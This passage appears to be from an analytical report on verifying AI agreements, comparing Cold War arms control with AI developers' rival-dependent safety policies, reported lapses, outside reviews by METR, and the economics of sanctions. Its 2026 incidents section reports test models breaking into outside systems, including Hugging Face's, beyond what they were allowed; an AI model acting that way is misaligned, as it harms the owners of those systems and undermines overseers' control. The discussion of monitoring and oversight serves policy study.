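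The safety margins in a limit on training compute would need revision more often than those in a limit on launchers. No one knows exactly how much compute makes a model dangerous, and the amount falls as methods improve. If training efficiency doubled every year, a safety margin of 30 per cent would be gone in less than five months.

The patience shown in some Cold War disputes would work badly in AI agreements. The United States took almost four years to resolve the question of the Soviet silos and waited six years for a promise to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. The training run in the earlier example takes less than four months, and once it is finished the developer can copy the model to other sites. A government can watch a radar being dismantled but has no comparable way to check that every copy of a model has been deleted. Daley argues that monitors who discover a run after it has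 finished provide information but no warning.

This matters most if a short lead becomes a lasting one. Gan's main example assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. In the underlying simulation, however, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes a leader that waits until the end, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first. A government can investigate for longer if it expects to recover from a temporary loss of its lead, but has a stronger reason to act early, even on imperfect evidence, if it expects a breach to bring its rival permanent dominance.

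Acting early on poor evidence is also dangerous. A mistaken restart can set off the race that the treaty was meant to prevent, and in Gan's example it raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 40 per cent. An attack on a data centre could start a war. The scenario behind the model has much higher risks, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if a race begins at the start of the pause. In that scenario, the threat of retaliation deters nobody for the first six months, because the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after correctly finding a violation.

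An AI treaty could require a developer to freeze a suspected run for two weeks while inspectors read its logs, much as the Soviet Union held back new submarines in 1976 until it had caught up with its dismantling. A false alarm would delay the developer's work by two weeks, and a cheat would gain nothing from prolonging the talks. A freeze would not help against a run that inspectors could not find. A rival could also abuse the right to demand freezes by challenging one run after another, so the parties would have to agree on how many each could demand a year. Washington and Moscow argued over a similar limit on inspections in 1963.

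## Missed safety commitments among AI developers

Governments are still discussing what to promise one another about AI, but the companies that build it have been publishing safety rules since 2023. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, counts twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A typical policy lists dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place when a model acquires them.

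Companies do not make these commitments to one another, and they have said little about how they would respond if a rival broke its own. They still watch each other, because safeguards take time and computing power, and a company that skips them can release its models sooner. Some companies' rules explicitly depend on what rivals do, which is a weak form of reciprocity.

### Promises that depend on rivals

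OpenAI added the plainest clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after it appeared. If every company followed the same rule, one careless developer could lead the others to weaken their safeguards towards its own level, though not below it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version.

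Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

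| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence about every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model | Match or exceed their overall level, and delay if necessary |
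| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

OpenAI's clause loosens its rules when there is evidence that a rival is behaving badly, while Anthropic's commitments tighten its rules when there is evidence that rivals are behaving well or have fallen behind. When information is poor, Anthropic is therefore free to proceed, while OpenAI remains bound by its stricter rules. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors with strong safeguards, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to prove it. All four would succeed only 41 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the second commitment would not apply, even though every competitor had strong safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information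 to tell whether a situation applies, and adds that it might also pause in other circumstances.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its February 2025 framework, saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many organisations would have to do so, or how similar their protocols would have to be. The latest version it lists is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that this version still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, so Google would largely decide for itself whether rivals were doing enough.

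### Lapses since 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic published its first review of its compliance with its safety policy. It had finished one set of tests three days late, changed some placeholder tests when the policy was unclear about how to record such changes, and run some tests without standard prompting techniques that might have improved the model's performance. The second lapse arose from unclear wording, and the other two look like slips in following a new procedure. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and no rival seems to have responded publicly.

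That month Anthropic also relaxed the timetable, requiring a full assessment after every six months of accumulated improvements instead of every three. It said the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. That may well be right, but a state that missed a treaty deadline would need the other side's consent to change the deadline.

Google's lapse lasted longer, and outsiders noticed it. In March 2025 the company publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a safety report, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all significant new public releases. Google said that the model was experimental and that a report would follow when it became generally available. It published a short report about three weeks after the release and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed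 a letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google maintained that it was keeping them.

Google chose when to publish, and it could defend its timing because the pledge set no deadline and "release" had no agreed meaning. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI did not cite Google's delay, so this looks more like two companies interpreting vague promises in their own favour than like retaliation.

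The accidents of 2026 were more serious. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. The company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. It also made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 per cent more computing. A rival would be strongly tempted to skip such monitoring, because it could then do about a fifth more training with the same chips. But OpenAI's announcement could also trigger Anthropic's third commitment if Anthropic judged the monitoring significantly better than its own.

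*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four accidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

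The clearest failure of a promised safeguard was in Anthropic's protection against misuse of its models for weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons but still rated it no higher than "low". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses in the same document, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

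Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have cited the other's accidents as a reason to relax its own rules. The closest thing to retaliation was Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge, but Anthropic did so in response to competitors' speed, not a particular breach.

### Why rivals cannot rely on the record

Most of these lapses are public because the company responsible reported them, so a company that looks harder for its own lapses can appear less safe. Suppose one developer has four lapses in a year and publishes three, while another has ten and publishes two. A rival that counted announcements would conclude that the second developer is more reliable. The important tests also take place in private, on models that outsiders cannot use.

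Even a reported change can be hard to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team still existed. A rival would have to decide whether a reorganisation had weakened the safeguards, and could not tell this from an organisation chart.

Vague terms add to the difficulty. "Comparable safeguards" and "strong evidence" have no agreed measure, and one company may use several definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws such as the European Union's AI Act, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research for the second time in four months and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".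 Competitors have little basis for accusing a company of violating a threshold that the company itself struggles to apply.

### What an outside reviewer can confirm

An independent reviewer can check some of this. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that models pursuing unintended aims posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was correct as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published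 evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore check whether the evidence supported the conclusion and whether the public version gave too favourable a picture. They could not establish that the evidence was complete, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. That report would not have included a gap that the company had failed to notice, as it did with its classifiers. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

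The terms changed in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company gave up its veto over publication. Anthropic kept the right to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

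The first results appeared on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), adds that even with better access, much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic did not publish most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so competitors could not check the reasons for METR's conclusions.

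They therefore have to trust METR, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they should not. It cites social ties between METR staff and AI company employees, a shared workplace, a shortage of staff, and Anthropic's power to withdraw any authority it has granted. The last objection is the strongest, because a company could end the arrangement when a finding was about to hurt it. METR has published unwelcome conclusions, which is some evidence of independence, but those conclusions did not require Anthropic to stop anything.

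### When honest companies stay out

Suppose developers set up a formal scheme in which members accept common safety rules and a reviewer can sanction violations. The sanction might be public censure or the loss of a certificate that large customers require. Let *V* be the value of membership to a company, *C* the cost of complying, *p* the chance that the reviewer wrongly sanctions a company that complied, and *F* the cost of the sanction. An honest company gains by joining only if

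*V* − *C* > *pF*.

If membership is worth $100 million a year to a company and compliance costs $60 million, the company gains $40 million a year by joining. With a sanction that costs $500 million, it will join only if the chance of being wrongly sanctioned is below 8 per cent a year.

A smaller sanction would make joining safer, but it must still deter cheating. As with a launcher limit, deterrence depends on how much more likely cheats are to be sanctioned than honest members. Suppose that secretly breaking the rules gains a member $200 million, that membership is worth $40 million to an honest company, and that the reviewer catches half of all cheats. If 5 per cent of honest members are falsely sanctioned, any penalty between about $444 million and $800 million will deter cheating and still attract honest companies. If 10 per cent are, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter cheating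 but stay below $400 million to attract honest companies, so no penalty will do both.

With a penalty of $450 million, the scheme would then deter honest companies and attract the cheaters it was meant to exclude. An honest company would lose $5 million on average by joining, while a company that joined and cheated would gain $15 million. Each honest company that stayed out would also make membership less valuable to any others that had joined to make sure their rivals followed the same rules.

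### Repairing lapses without a cartel

Protecting companies that report their own accidents would reduce false sanctions. Members could agree not to penalise a lapse that a company disclosed within, say, two weeks and repaired within a month. Customers and courts might still punish it, but rivals would not use the report as a reason to weaken their own safeguards. The protection should not cover deliberate breaches or a second failure of the same kind, or companies would have less reason to prevent accidents. Anthropic already offers similar protection to its staff, who can report possible violations of its policy anonymously and are protected from retaliation. It also plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures.

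Deadlines for repair would give a reviewer time to correct its own mistakes. If a month of questions cleared half of all false findings, their rate would fall from 10 to 5 per cent and the scheme in the example would be workable again. Somewhat similarly, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to the text. A deadline suits a document or a broken classifier better than a model already loose on someone else's network, where a company should have to stop the test at once.

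One reviewer could also work inside several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In November, a month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would work on its premises, under rules that cover disputes and conflicts of interest. OpenAI may have been reciprocating Anthropic's cooperative step, but both companies were under similar political pressure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that companies had already pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside evaluators.

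Competition law allows for most of this cooperation, but a joint promise to delay new models, or a collective refusal to deal with a company that broke the group's rules, would be much riskier without a government's approval. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions may not make them legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. European law can exempt an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, provided that consumers share the benefit and the agreement restricts competition no more than necessary. Common testing standards and reports of security flaws therefore carry fairly little legal risk, and American authorities said in 2014 that companies could usually share information about cyber threats.

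A neutral reviewer reduces this risk because it can tell each company whether a rival's safeguards meet a common standard without revealing release dates or technical plans. Anthropic's policy lets its external reviewers publish criticism of the company but not confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Under these terms, a reviewer could report that monitoring was switched on but might need special permission to publish how much computing a training run had used, the quantity that most proposed treaties would limit.
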